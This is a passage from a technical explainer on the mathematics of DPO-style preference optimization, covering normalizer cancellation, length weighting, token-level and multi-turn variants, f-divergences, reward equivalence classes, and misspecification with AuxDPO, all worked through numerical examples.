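| OlympiadBench | 42.1 | 47.0 | 38.7 ± 0.7 | 39.6 ± 1.1 |

GVPO did better throughout, but the gaps were much smaller in the repeated runs than in the single runs on the larger model. AIME is the only benchmark where the gap in the repeated runs is large compared with the chance variation between runs.

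In a separate summarization test, three people compared summaries for 100 prompts and preferred GVPO's to DPO's 66% of the time. GVPO used a reward model's numerical scores, whereas the DPO loss uses only which response is better, so the result reflects differences in both the training information and the loss.

Expanding the square in the GVPO loss gives a reward term, a term for the variance of log π_θ within the group, and a term for its covariance with log π_ref. Zhang and colleagues also tested the loss without some of these terms. When they removed either the variance or the covariance term, the model produced incoherent text and scored zero on all five tests. Both reduced losses still have zero-sum weights, so the normalizer cancels, but that isn't enough to make a loss good. Without the covariance term, for instance, the reference policy disappears from the loss, which then favors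 a policy proportional to exp(R/β) over all possible strings of tokens, most of which are gibberish.

*GVPO++* shows that n ideal training steps produce the policy that is optimal for the original objective with β/n in place of β. This is because, in practice, GVPO uses the policy from the previous step as its reference. Each ideal step multiplies the probabilities by exp(R/β) and renormalizes, so n steps multiply the initial probabilities by exp(nR/β) and renormalize. In the running example, two steps with β = 1 give probabilities of 1/11, 2/11 and 8/11, the same as one step with β = 0.5.

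The 2026 paper also applies the loss to distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher π_t. It sets β = 1 and takes log(π_t/π_ref) as the score. The reference policy then cancels too, leaving

½ Σ_i [ log(π_θ(y_i|x)/π_t(y_i|x)) − group average ]²

This loss uses only the probabilities of whole responses, so the two models can divide text into tokens differently.

### Response length and unequal β

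The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, which gives developers a reason to divide by its length |y|. Suppose that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with r(x,y)/|y| in place of r(x,y). Substituting the inverted formula leaves a remainder in the difference:

β log Z(x) (1/|y_w| − 1/|y_l|)

The rewards now have weights 1/|y_w| and −1/|y_l|, which add to zero only if the responses have the same length.

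Suppose C has 10 tokens and B has 20. With β = 1 and Z = 2, the length-adjusted reward difference is (ln 4)/10 − (ln 2)/20, or 0.104. The log-ratios alone give (ln 2)/10 − 0, or 0.069. The difference between these, 0.035, is the remainder, ln 2 × (1/10 − 1/20). If all rewards rise by 5, the log-ratios still give 0.069, but the length-adjusted reward difference becomes 0.354. A developer can train without the remainder, but the loss then no longer follows from the KL-penalized objective and this preference model.

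SimPO, another method from 2024, avoids the issue by defining its reward directly as (β/|y|) log π_θ(y|x), with no reference policy. It requires the preferred response's reward to exceed the other response's by a fixed margin. Because SimPO doesn't derive this reward from an optimal policy, there is no normalizer to cancel, and the argument that links DPO to the RLHF objective doesn't apply.

*GVPO++* keeps both length weights and cancellation by changing the order of operations. It gives each response a positive weight f(x,y), such as 1/|y|^α, and defines new distributions P_θ and P_t proportional to π_θ^f and π_t^f. Their normalizers, Z_θ and Z_t, enter after the weighting:

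log(P_θ/P_t) = f(x,y) log(π_θ/π_t) − log(Z_θ/Z_t)

The last term is the same for every response, so centring removes it. Zhang and colleagues prove that P_θ = P_t only if π_θ = π_t, so the teacher remains the unique target.

With this version, a student with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 36.0% on the five mathematics tests with one teacher and 35.4% with another, compared with 24.8% and 27.8% for a policy-gradient method. Results were generally worse with little or no length weighting, so the weights account for part of the gain.

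Unequal values of β also prevent log Z(x) from cancelling, as unequal lengths do. Suppose π* is optimal for β, but a loss multiplies the preferred response's log-ratio by β_w and the rejected one's by β_l. Since log(π*/π_ref) = r/β − log Z(x), the difference between the scaled log-ratios contains −(β_w − β_l) log Z(x). With β_w = 1, β_l = 0.5 and Z = 2, that term is about −0.35. If β varies only from prompt to prompt, log Z(x) still cancels because both responses share the same β.

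### Tokens and conversations

So far, each response has counted as a single choice. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, treat every token as a separate decision. The state s is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action a is the next token. Let V*(s) be the highest value of the KL-penalized objective attainable from s onward, with V* = 0 at the end of the response. The optimal policy then satisfies

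β log[π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = r(s,a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

where s′ is the next state. Every state has its own normalizer, exp(V*(s)/β). But when we add the equation over all tokens, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the value at the prompt s₀ survives:

Σ_t β log[π*(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)] = Σ_t r(s_t,a_t) − V*(s₀)

V*(s₀) equals β log Z(x), and it cancels between two responses to the same prompt. *2D-DPO* (2024) uses the same telescoping sum to derive its token-level loss.

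The running example shows the mechanism if B and C begin with the same token b and A begins with another. After b, the reference policy gives B and C equal probability, so V*(b) = ln(½ × 2 + ½ × 4) = ln 3. The value at the prompt is ln 2. In C, the first token has a log-ratio of ln 3 − ln 2 and the second has ln 4 − ln 3. The ln 3 terms cancel when these are added, leaving ln 2, the log-ratio reward of C.

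This argument assumes that the current state and the model's token fully determine the next state. That is true while the model is writing, and it stays true if a tool such as a calculator always returns the same output. It fails when a user or tool replies at random. The policy can then plan only for the average value of the next state, so V*(s′) in the first equation becomes an expectation, and the sum gains an extra term:

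Σ_t { E[V*(s_{t+1})] − V*(s_{t+1}) }

This is the expected value of each next state minus the value of the one that actually occurred. It differs between two conversations, so it doesn't cancel.

Suppose a user replies helpfully or unhelpfully with equal probability, and the conversation earns a reward of 2 after a helpful reply and 0 after an unhelpful one, whatever the model writes. The optimal policy is then the reference policy, so all log-ratios are zero. Yet the rewards differ by 2, and labelers would prefer the conversation with the helpful reply 88% of the time. DPO would raise the probability of the model's later words in that conversation and lower it in the other, although neither should change. Rafailov and colleagues propose multi-turn dialogue and web-browsing agents as future uses of their result, but their proof covers only deterministic transitions. If two conversations share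 the same history up to the model's final turn, that history acts as the prompt and the normalizer cancels as usual.

Another option is to assume that people judge the quality of the model's decisions instead of the total reward. An action's advantage measures this quality as the action's expected value minus the value of the state. Under the optimal policy, the advantage equals the log-ratio term, with no normalizer. The 2024 paper notes that contrastive preference learning uses this kind of preference model and so applies beyond deterministic text generation.

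Token-level DPO (TDPO) also relies on advantages, but measures them relative to the reference policy's average choice. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, notes that its normalization terms cancel when the KL divergence is taken token by token. At each state, the value of a token is β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(s). Its average under π_ref is −β KL(π_ref‖π) + β log Z(s). Subtracting the average removes Z(s) and leaves

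β log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] + β KL(π_ref‖π)

This is also centring, but the average is over the vocabulary instead of a group of responses. A model already computes probabilities for its whole vocabulary at every step, so the average takes little extra compute. The KL terms stay in the loss because they differ between the two responses.

Direct multi-turn preference optimization (DMPO), a method for language agents, penalizes the policy for differing from the reference in how often it reaches each combination of state and action. This gives one normalizer Z for the entire task, so each turn contributes the same β log Z. Conversations of different lengths contain this term a different number of times, so DMPO divides each total by a factor that depends on the number of turns, which makes the terms match and cancel. Length normalization, which breaks the cancellation in DPO, restores it here.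 The weakness of the derivation is that it treats the frequencies as freely adjustable, although a policy can reach a state only as often as earlier actions and replies lead there. Enforcing that constraint would bring back a separate term for each state.

### Other divergences

The KL divergence is one of a family called f-divergences, which have the form

D_f(π, π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) f(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

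for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. The choice f(t) = t log t gives the KL penalty used so far. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, ask which other members of the family allow a loss like DPO's.

For a divergence defined by a function f whose derivative f′ is not a logarithm, multiplying the reference policy by a function of the reward and dividing by Z(x) doesn't generally give the optimal policy. If we assume that form anyway, solving for the reward gives β f′(Z(x) π*/π_ref), and subtracting two rewards doesn't remove Z(x) because it is inside f′. Since the assumed form is generally wrong, this result doesn't rule out cancellation for these divergences.

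The correct derivation adds a multiplier for each constraint. One multiplier, λ(x), makes the probabilities sum to one. Another, α(y) ≥ 0, keeps the probability of response y from becoming negative, and it can be positive only if that probability is zero. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

r(x,y) = β f′(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + λ(x) − α(y)

The term λ(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The term α(y) depends on the response, so it may not cancel. It is zero if the optimal policy gives every response nonzero probability, which is guaranteed when f′(t) goes to −∞ as t approaches zero. The KL divergence in either direction and the Jensen–Shannon divergence all meet this condition.

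For the forward KL divergence, f(t) = −log t and the reward is −β π_ref/π* + λ(x). In the running example with β = 1, λ is about 1.868 and the optimal probabilities of A, B and C are 0.268, 0.213 and 0.519. The terms −β π_ref/π* are −1.868, −1.174 and −0.481, and adding λ to each recovers the rewards 0, 0.693 and 1.386. In an experiment on dialogue data, Wang and colleagues found that this version matched human preferences less often than ordinary DPO (54.3% against 67.2%) but produced more varied text.

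The chi-squared divergence, with f(t) = (t − 1)², doesn't meet the condition because its slope at zero is only −2. With β = 0.25 in the example, the optimal policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0, 0.327 and 0.673. Any reward for A below about 0.04 leads to the same policy, so the policy doesn't determine A's reward.

*Group Orthogonalized Policy Optimization* (Wang, 2026) uses a penalty of this kind with scored groups of responses. As long as no probability reaches zero, the multiplier is the average reward under the reference policy. Wang centres the scores within each group and shows that the group's multiplier is then exactly zero. This result doesn't extend to the full distribution, because the average over a few samples only estimates the average over all responses.

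Chi-squared penalties remain of interest because they restrain the policy more strongly than KL and reduce over-optimization, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). Adding any KL term, however small, to the chi-squared penalty makes the slope at zero unbounded again, so every response keeps some probability and the multiplier cancels.

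## Why every reward class contains one log-ratio reward

DPO searches only among log-ratio rewards, and most reward functions don't have that form. In the running example, A, B and C have rewards 0, ln 2 and ln 4. With β = 1, a policy with exactly these log-ratio rewards would need probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which sum to 2. Rafailov and colleagues prove that searching only among log-ratio rewards still doesn't exclude any optimal policies. They sort reward functions into classes whose members agree on everything that matters for training, and show that each class contains exactly one log-ratio reward.

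### Reward equivalence classes

Two reward functions r and r′ are equivalent if they differ only by a prompt-only shift:

r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x) for some function f

Every reward function is equivalent to itself (take f = 0). If r′ is r plus f, then r is r′ minus f, so the relation holds in both directions. Two shifts in a row add up to a single shift. Every reward function therefore belongs to exactly one reward equivalence class.

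In the example, (0, ln 2, ln 4) and (ln 4, ln 8, ln 16) are in the same class because each entry of the second is larger by ln 4. Doubling the first to (0, ln 4, ln 16) puts it in a different class, because this raises the probability that C beats B from 2/3 to 4/5. Adding the same constant to every reward cannot change that probability.

**Lemma 1 states that equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities.** Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(f(x)) at each stage of a Plackett–Luce ranking, and this factor cancels just as Z(x)^β did earlier. Bradley–Terry is the case with two responses. Conversely, two rewards that give the same probability for every pair of responses can differ only by a prompt-only shift, because the logistic function is one-to-one, so equal probabilities imply equal reward differences.

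**Lemma 2: equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy.** The shift multiplies the normalizer by exp(f(x)/β), so with Z_r for the normalizer that belongs to r,

π*_{r′}(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) exp(f(x)/β) / [exp(f(x)/β) Z_r(x)] = π*_r(y|x)

Conversely, two rewards r and r′ with the same optimal policy are in the same class, because the inverted formula gives r′ − r = β log Z_{r′}(x) − β log Z_r(x), which depends only on the prompt.

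For a fixed β and reference policy, each class therefore corresponds to one set of preference probabilities and one optimal policy. Someone who knew every preference probability could work out the optimal policy without learning the reward itself.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from an agent's behavior, has a similar result. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that behavior identifies the reward only up to a class, and uses the logarithm of the agent's policy as a simple representative of that class. That setting has no reference policy, so log π takes the place of the log-ratio.

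### The projection onto a log-ratio reward

Theorem 1 of the DPO paper states that every class contains a log-ratio reward. To find it, take any reward r and subtract β times the logarithm of its normalizer:

P_r(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log Z_r(x)

The subtracted term, β log Z_r(x), depends only on the prompt, so P_r is in the same class as r. The inverted formula gives P_r(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log Z_r(x) = β log[π*_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], so P_r is also a log-ratio reward.

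Rafailov and colleagues call this operation a projection. The name fits because a second application changes nothing: the normalizer of a log-ratio reward is always one, as shown earlier, and the logarithm of one is zero. In the example, r and r + ln 4 have different normalizers but the same projection:

| Reward | A | B | C | Z | β log Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r | 0 | ln 2 | ln 4 | 2 | ln 2 |
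| r + ln 4 | ln 4 | ln 8 | ln 16 | 8 | ln 8 |
| Projection of either | −ln 2 | 0 | ln 2 | 1 | 0 |

The extra ln 4 in the second row raises β log Z by ln 4 as well, so subtraction removes it.

Proposition 1 adds that no class contains two log-ratio rewards. Suppose that policies π and π′ had log-ratio rewards in the same class:

β log[π′(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + f(x)

Dividing by β and taking exponentials gives π′(y|x) = π(y|x) exp(f(x)/β). Each policy sums to one over all responses, so summing both sides gives 1 = exp(f(x)/β). Therefore f(x) = 0, and the two rewards are identical.

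The normalizer gives a shorter proof of both results. A reward is a log-ratio reward exactly when its normalizer, the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) over y, equals one for every prompt x. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies the normalizer by exp(f(x)/β). This factor takes each positive value exactly once as f(x) varies, so for each prompt exactly one shift makes the normalizer equal one.

With three possible responses, a reward is a point in three-dimensional space, and each class is a straight line in the direction (1, 1, 1). The log-ratio rewards form a curved surface that each line crosses once.

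### What the theorem claims

Rafailov and colleagues conclude that "we do not lose any generality in our reward model." This is true of reward classes but not of individual reward functions. The reward (0, ln 2, ln 4) is not a log-ratio reward of any policy, so DPO can't recover it exactly. DPO can recover only (−ln 2, 0, ln 2), which is lower by ln 2 for every response but leads to the same preferences and the same policy.

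*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates how the projection discards the absolute level of the rewards, using a choice between keeping and replacing an engine. The engine's mileage stands for the prompt, and the two actions are the responses. With β = 0.5, the normalizer at low mileage is 4.5806, so the projection lowers both rewards by 0.76. At high mileage the normalizer is 0.8175, so the projection raises both rewards by 0.10. At each mileage, the projection leaves the difference between the two rewards unchanged.

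Choosing the member whose normalizer is one is a convention. RLHF developers commonly use another, shifting a reward model's outputs so that they average zero. In the example, a zero average under the reference policy gives (−0.520, 0.173, 0.866). The advantage of a normalizer of one is that multiplying π_ref by exp(r/β) gives the optimal policy directly, with no sum to compute.

The representative also depends on β. With β = 0.5, the representative of the same class is (−0.852, −0.159, 0.534), the log-ratio rewards of the policy (1/11, 2/11, 8/11). The same policy can also correspond to different classes at different values of β. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* points out that multiplying the reward and β by the same positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged. For example, the policy (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) implies that C beats B with probability 2/3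 if β = 1, but with probability 4/5 if β = 2.

Even when the theorem holds, the optimal policy can produce a less preferred response more often than a preferred one. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. With the usual rewards and β = 1, the optimal policy is about (0.75, 0.08, 0.17). Four out of five people prefer C to A, yet the policy produces A more than four times as often as C. C's log-ratio reward is still ln 4 higher than A's, because log-ratio rewards measure the change from the reference policy.

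The cancellation holds for any finite rewards, and with accurate preference probabilities DPO and RLHF have the same optimum in this case. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues from cases like this that the two methods are equivalent only if the optimal policy prefers the responses that people prefer, but that condition isn't necessary. The problem is that the shared optimum may be undesirable if the reference policy is poor. The paper proposes constrained preference optimization, which changes the objective by adding a constraint that favors policies that rank responses as people do.

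### The assumptions

The theorem needs a reference policy that gives every response a positive probability. If π_ref can't produce a response, the penalty for producing it is infinite, so the optimal policy avoids it whatever its reward. If the reference probabilities in the example were 0, 0.5 and 0.5, the optimal policy would be (0, 1/3, 2/3) for every finite reward of A. The log-ratio for A would then involve 0/0, and we couldn't tell from the policy whether people prefer A to B. Language models normally give every response a positive probability, so they satisfy the assumption.

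β must be positive. With β = 0 there is no penalty, and the best policy always answers C. It would do so equally for rewards of (0, ln 2, ln 4) and (0, 0, 10), so the policy no longer identifies the class. A negative β would turn the penalty into a bonus for moving away from the reference policy. The formula for π* would then give the worst policy instead of the best, because J(π) = −β[KL(π‖π*) − log Z(x)] would increase with the distance from π*.

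The normalizer Z(x) must be finite, and it always is when there are finitely many possible responses with finite rewards. It can be infinite if responses have no maximum length. For example, there might be one response of each length n, with reference probability 2⁻ⁿ and reward n ln 2. With β = 1, each term of Z(x) is 2⁻ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1, so the sum is infinite. No optimal policy exists in this case, because every policy can be improved. Raising β to 2 makes the sum finite, at about 2.41. Real systems limit the length of responses, so this problem matters mostly in theory.

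### Preferences that always go one way

The assumption of finite rewards causes more trouble in practice. Under the Bradley–Terry model, finite rewards always give the lower-reward response a nonzero probability of being preferred. If everyone prefers C to B, the logistic function would have to equal 1, which requires an infinite reward difference. DPO can approach this only by driving the policy's probability of B toward zero relative to that of C.

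No choice of β prevents this, because the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows. A smaller β requires a larger change in the policy. To give C a 99% chance of beating B, the policy must raise the odds of C against B by a factor of 99 if β = 1, and by a factor of 99¹⁰, or about 10²⁰, if β = 0.1.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues introduced IPO to address this problem in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) summarizes their argument that when preferences are deterministic or nearly so, DPO overfits the comparisons, which weakens the effect of the KL penalty. IPO avoids this because its squared loss is lowest at a margin of only 1/2, even when everyone prefers the same response. The difference between the two log-ratios is then 1/(2β), so a larger β keeps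 the two responses closer to their original odds.

The labels for a pair are often unanimous, even though the preferences behind them probably rarely are. Many datasets contain only one label per pair, and even repeated labels often agree. In the example, C beats A with probability 4/5, so three independent labelers all choose C about half the time (0.8³ = 0.512). When they do, the reward difference that best fits their labels is infinite, although the true difference is ln 4.

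A separate reward model fitted to the same labels would have the same problem, but developers stop its training while the rewards are still finite, and reinforcement learning then balances those rewards against the KL penalty. DPO has no second stage where the penalty could apply. Its margins stay finite only because training stops or the network can't fit all the labels at once. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Fisch and colleagues, which found that DPO's implicit rewards tend toward infinite size and often leave even preferred responses with almost no probability.

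### When the model cannot represent every policy

The last assumption is that the policy can be any probability distribution over responses. Real language models don't satisfy this assumption, because an unrestricted policy would need a separate adjustable number for nearly every possible response, and their billions of weights are far too few for that.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) shows that fitting a reward and fitting a policy are the same problem, even when the choice of rewards and policies is restricted, if the available policies are exactly the optimal policies for the available rewards. The result applies to exact optimization, so two real training runs could still end with different models.

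Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO does when the true reward has no equivalent among the log-ratio rewards that the network can express. Statisticians call a model misspecified in this situation. For one pair of responses, let p* be the true probability that the first wins and p_θ the probability implied by the policy. With unlimited labels, the average DPO loss for the pair is

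−p* log p_θ − (1 − p*) log(1 − p_θ) = d(p*‖p_θ) + H(p*)

where d is the KL divergence between the two win probabilities. H(p*) measures the disagreement among labelers and doesn't depend on the policy. If the data contain n_i comparisons of pair i, DPO therefore minimizes

Σ_i n_i d(p*_i‖p_θ,i)

If the network can express some member of the true reward's class, all the divergences can be zero at once. The number of times people compared each pair then makes no difference, provided the data link all the responses through comparisons. If the network can't express any member of the class, DPO has to fit some pairs at the expense of others, and it favors the pairs that people compared most often. Gopalan and colleagues describe this as a projection of the true reward onto the set of rewards that the policy can express. This projection can change the preferences, unlike the one in Theorem 1.

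Their example has one prompt and three responses with true rewards (2, 3, 1), so the second response is best. The policy has a single weight θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, which makes all three equally likely. Raising the probability of the first response relative to the third always lowers that of the second. No value of θ fits all three reward differences:

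| Comparison | True reward difference | Log-ratio difference | βθ that would fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First minus third | 1 | βθ | 1 |
| Second minus first | 1 | −2βθ | −0.5 |
| Second minus third | 2 | −βθ | −2 |

If most of the data compare the first response with the third, DPO makes θ positive, and the best response loses probability. The next table shows how the solution depends on the comparison counts. Each comparison follows the Bradley–Terry model with the true rewards, and β = 1.

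| Data or method | θ | Policy | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, 50 comparisons of first and third, 5 of each other pair | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 1.90 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 2.17 |
| DPO, first and second only | −0.50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.31 | 2.20 |
| Best policy for the RLHF objective | −1.0 | 0.09, 0.66, 0.25 | 2.42 |

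With the unbalanced data, DPO makes the best response the least likely of the three and lowers the average reward below that of the starting model. The calculation uses the exact preference probabilities and the exact minimum of the loss, so neither noise nor poor optimization explains the result. Gopalan and colleagues prove the result for large β, but the log-ratio differences here depend only on the product βθ, so changing β rescales θ without removing the reversal.

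RLHF with an accurate reward model can't lower the average reward in this way. The reference policy has no penalty, so its score equals its average reward. Any policy that scores at least as high after the penalty is subtracted must have an average reward at least as high.

Equal counts don't guarantee an improvement either. Suppose the reference policy has θ = 2, which gives the three responses probabilities of 0.87, 0.02 and 0.12 and an average reward of 1.90. DPO with equal counts and β = 1 lowers θ to about 1.57. The average reward drops to 1.87 because most of the probability the first response loses goes to the third, the worst of the three.

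*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that RLHF can keep an advantage over DPO when the reward model is exact but the policy class is too small, even if DPO collects new comparisons during training with a sampling method designed for the purpose. If the reward model has too little capacity instead, DPO can do better, because it can still fit the preferences exactly while RLHF optimizes a wrong reward.

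### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number δ(x,y) to the log-ratio reward of each response in the data. The loss for a comparison becomes

−log σ( [s_θ(x,y_w) + δ(x,y_w)] − [s_θ(x,y_l) + δ(x,y_l)] )

The purpose of δ is to absorb the part of the true reward that the policy can't express. Without any restriction, these numbers could account for every label by themselves, and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore requires

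E_x[ Σ_y π_ref(y|x) δ(x,y) ∇log π_ref(y|x) ] = 0

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights. The left-hand side is the direction in which δ, treated as a reward, would push the weights at the start of reinforcement learning. If it is zero, adding δ to the reward doesn't change the RLHF solution to a first approximation. The approximation is good when β is large and the policy stays close to π_ref.

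Every prompt-only shift meets this requirement, because the gradient of log π_ref averages to zero over responses. A network with limited capacity also allows other choices of δ, so its reward classes are in effect larger than those in Theorem 1.

In the three-response example, the gradients at θ = 0 are 1, −1 and 0, and the responses are equally likely, so the requirement is that δ be the same for the first two responses. The true reward then splits into two parts:

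(2, 3, 1) = −0.5 × (1, −1, 0) + (2.5, 2.5, 1)

The policy can express the first part, up to a prompt-only shift, with βθ = −0.5. The second part is a permitted δ. Together they fit all three comparisons exactly, so the counts no longer affect the answer. With β = 1, θ is −0.5 and the average reward is 2.20, even for the unbalanced data on which DPO gave the wrong answer.

Gopalan and colleagues tested the method on three language models with two benchmarks. MMLU-Pro consists of exam questions with ten possible answers, and RewardBench V2 contains better and worse responses to the same prompts. For the in-domain tests, they trained the models on 80% of a benchmark and tested them on the rest. For the transfer tests, they trained the models on UltraFeedback, a general dataset of preferences. A model succeeded when it scored the better response higher than the worse one. The table gives the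 percentage change in accuracy from the starting model.

| Model and benchmark | DPO, in-domain | AuxDPO, in-domain | DPO, transfer | AuxDPO, transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Pro | 57.1 | 63.3 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench V2 | 56.0 | 66.7 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU-Pro | 39.6 | 45.8 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, RewardBench V2 | 77.2 | 86.4 | 14.1 | 43.3 |
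| Qwen3 0.6B, MMLU-Pro | 53.1 | 61.8 | 11.3 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, RewardBench V2 | 55.1 | 65.3 | −8.2 | 18.4 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons, with the largest gaps in transfer to RewardBench V2. IPO beat AuxDPO once, in the transfer test of Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU-Pro (14.6 against 12.5). In another test, Llama 3.1 8B wrote out its answers to MMLU-Pro. The starting model got 25.4% right. In-domain training raised this to 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO, and training on UltraFeedback raised it to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO.

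These results show that the extra variables help, but not necessarily for the reason given. The variables could also act as slack for mislabeled pairs, which would reduce overfitting in any network. A better test is to vary the number of trainable weights, since fewer trainable weights allow fewer policies. Gopalan and colleagues did this with 20 random seeds per setting and report a significant advantage for AuxDPO when they trained only the last block of the network or a small adapter. That fits their explanation, but the gains in the table come from training all the weights, where limited capacity should matter least.

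### How far the large-β analysis applies

Unlike DPO's sensitivity to the counts, the guarantee for AuxDPO depends on β, because it treats the log-ratio rewards as linear in the weights and the RLHF objective as quadratic. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the errors from these approximations fall below any chosen tolerance once β is large enough. The required β depends on the maximum curvature of the network's log-probabilities as a function of the weights, which nobody knows for a real language model.

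The three-response example gives some idea of the error. The large-β formula puts the RLHF solution at θ = −1/(2β), which is also where AuxDPO ends up. The exact solution is different:

| β | Large-β formula | Exact RLHF solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | −0.05 | −0.053 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| 0.1 | −5 | −20 |

At β = 10, the approximation is off by about 5%. At β = 1, AuxDPO moves in the right direction but only half as far as it should. At β = 0.1, the default in the original DPO experiments, the two values of θ are far apart, although both policies choose the best response more than 99% of the time. At this setting, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds between two responses by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is a large change in the policy.

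A second gap between theory and practice arises when a model has many trainable weights. The requirement on δ gives one equation per trainable weight, while n comparisons supply only 2n unknowns, the values of δ. A small adapter can have fewer than 2n weights, which allows nonzero solutions. When all 8 billion weights of a model are trainable, the equations far outnumber the unknowns. If the gradients of the different responses are linearly independent, the only exact solution is δ = 0, and AuxDPO becomes ordinary DPO. For large models, AuxDPO therefore replaces the exact requirement with a penalty computed on each batch and adds a term that keeps δ from shrinking to zero, but the theorem doesn't cover this version.

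By the same arithmetic, the example of reversed preferences may not fully apply to a large language model. In that example, one weight had to fit three kinds of comparison. A large language model has many more weights than training comparisons, so it may be able to fit most of the comparisons without fitting others worse. Its limits are more likely to show in the probabilities it gives to responses outside the training data.

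## What the cancelled loss leaves undetermined

The theorem that each reward class contains exactly one log-ratio reward assumes that the reward differences among all possible responses are known. A typical preference dataset has only two responses per prompt, so DPO fits only the difference between those two. Many policies share that difference but assign very different probabilities to the other responses.

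### A shift shared by both responses

If training adds a number c to both log π_θ(y_w|x) and log π_θ(y_l|x), both log-ratio rewards change by βc, so the margin u and the loss stay the same. Each response becomes e^c times as probable. If c is negative, the probability removed from the pair goes to other responses, which do not appear in the loss.

A policy cannot shift all of its log-probabilities in this way, because its probabilities would no longer sum to one. If only two responses shift, the probabilities of the others can change to keep the sum at one.

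In the running example with β = 1, suppose people compare only B and C, and two thirds prefer C. The reference policy makes B and C equally probable, so the loss is smallest when the trained policy makes C twice as probable as B. Every policy of the form (1 − 3t, t, 2t), with t between 0 and 1/3, meets this condition.

| Policy (A, B, C) | Average loss | C beats B | B beats A | KL-penalized objective |
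| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | 0.637 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.621 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | 0.637 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.693 |
| (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) | 0.637 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.247 |
| (0.97, 0.01, 0.02) | 0.637 | 0.67 | 0.02 | −0.525 |

The policy (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) fits the comparisons perfectly. Yet it scores below the reference policy's 0.520 on the objective, and it lowers the probability of the preferred response C from 0.25 to 0.2.

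Comparing A with B removes the ambiguity. Two thirds of people prefer B, so B's ratio to its reference probability must be twice A's. The reference policy makes A twice as probable as B, so the trained policy must make them equally probable. Then 1 − 3t = t, which gives t = 1/4 and the optimal policy. Other shift-invariant losses, such as IPO, have the same ambiguity.

### Which comparisons are enough

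For more responses, draw a point for each possible response to a prompt and a line between any two that people compared. Reward differences add up along a path, so comparisons of A with B and B with C also fix the difference between A and C. Unlimited labels therefore determine all differences within a connected group of responses, but none between groups. If people follow the Bradley–Terry model, the policies that minimize the DPO loss are

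π(y|x) = c_i π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) for every response y in group i

where the c_i are any positive numbers that make the total equal one. The optimal policy has the same constant, 1/Z(x), in every group. With m groups, m − 1 of the constants are free. When people compare only B and C, the groups are {A} and {B, C}. The optimal policy has constants of 0.5 and 0.5, and (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) has 1.4 and 0.2.

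A response that nobody compared forms a group of its own, so nearly every possible response to a real prompt is a separate group. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, prove that one such response prevents the DPO loss from having a unique minimizer. They multiply the probability of every other response by the same factor below one and give the remaining probability to the uncompared response. The new probabilities still sum to one, and the loss is the same.

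*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) contains a similar result, in which the factor can be arbitrarily small. DPO therefore has solutions that almost never produce any response in the data. The paper also proves that the RLHF optimum is the only solution if the sampling distribution covers every response and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

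With a limited number of labels, even a connected graph may leave some differences between responses undetermined. Suppose people compare C with A and with B, and C wins every time. The loss then falls toward zero as both margins grow, whatever the difference between A and B. Hong and colleagues list this among the cases with multiple minimizers, although strictly it has no finite minimizer.

An RLHF reward model trained only on B and C also lacks information about A, so it extrapolates A's reward from the other two and may be wrong. But once the reward model is fixed, reinforcement learning has a single optimum, because the policy produces A during training and the KL penalty applies to A.

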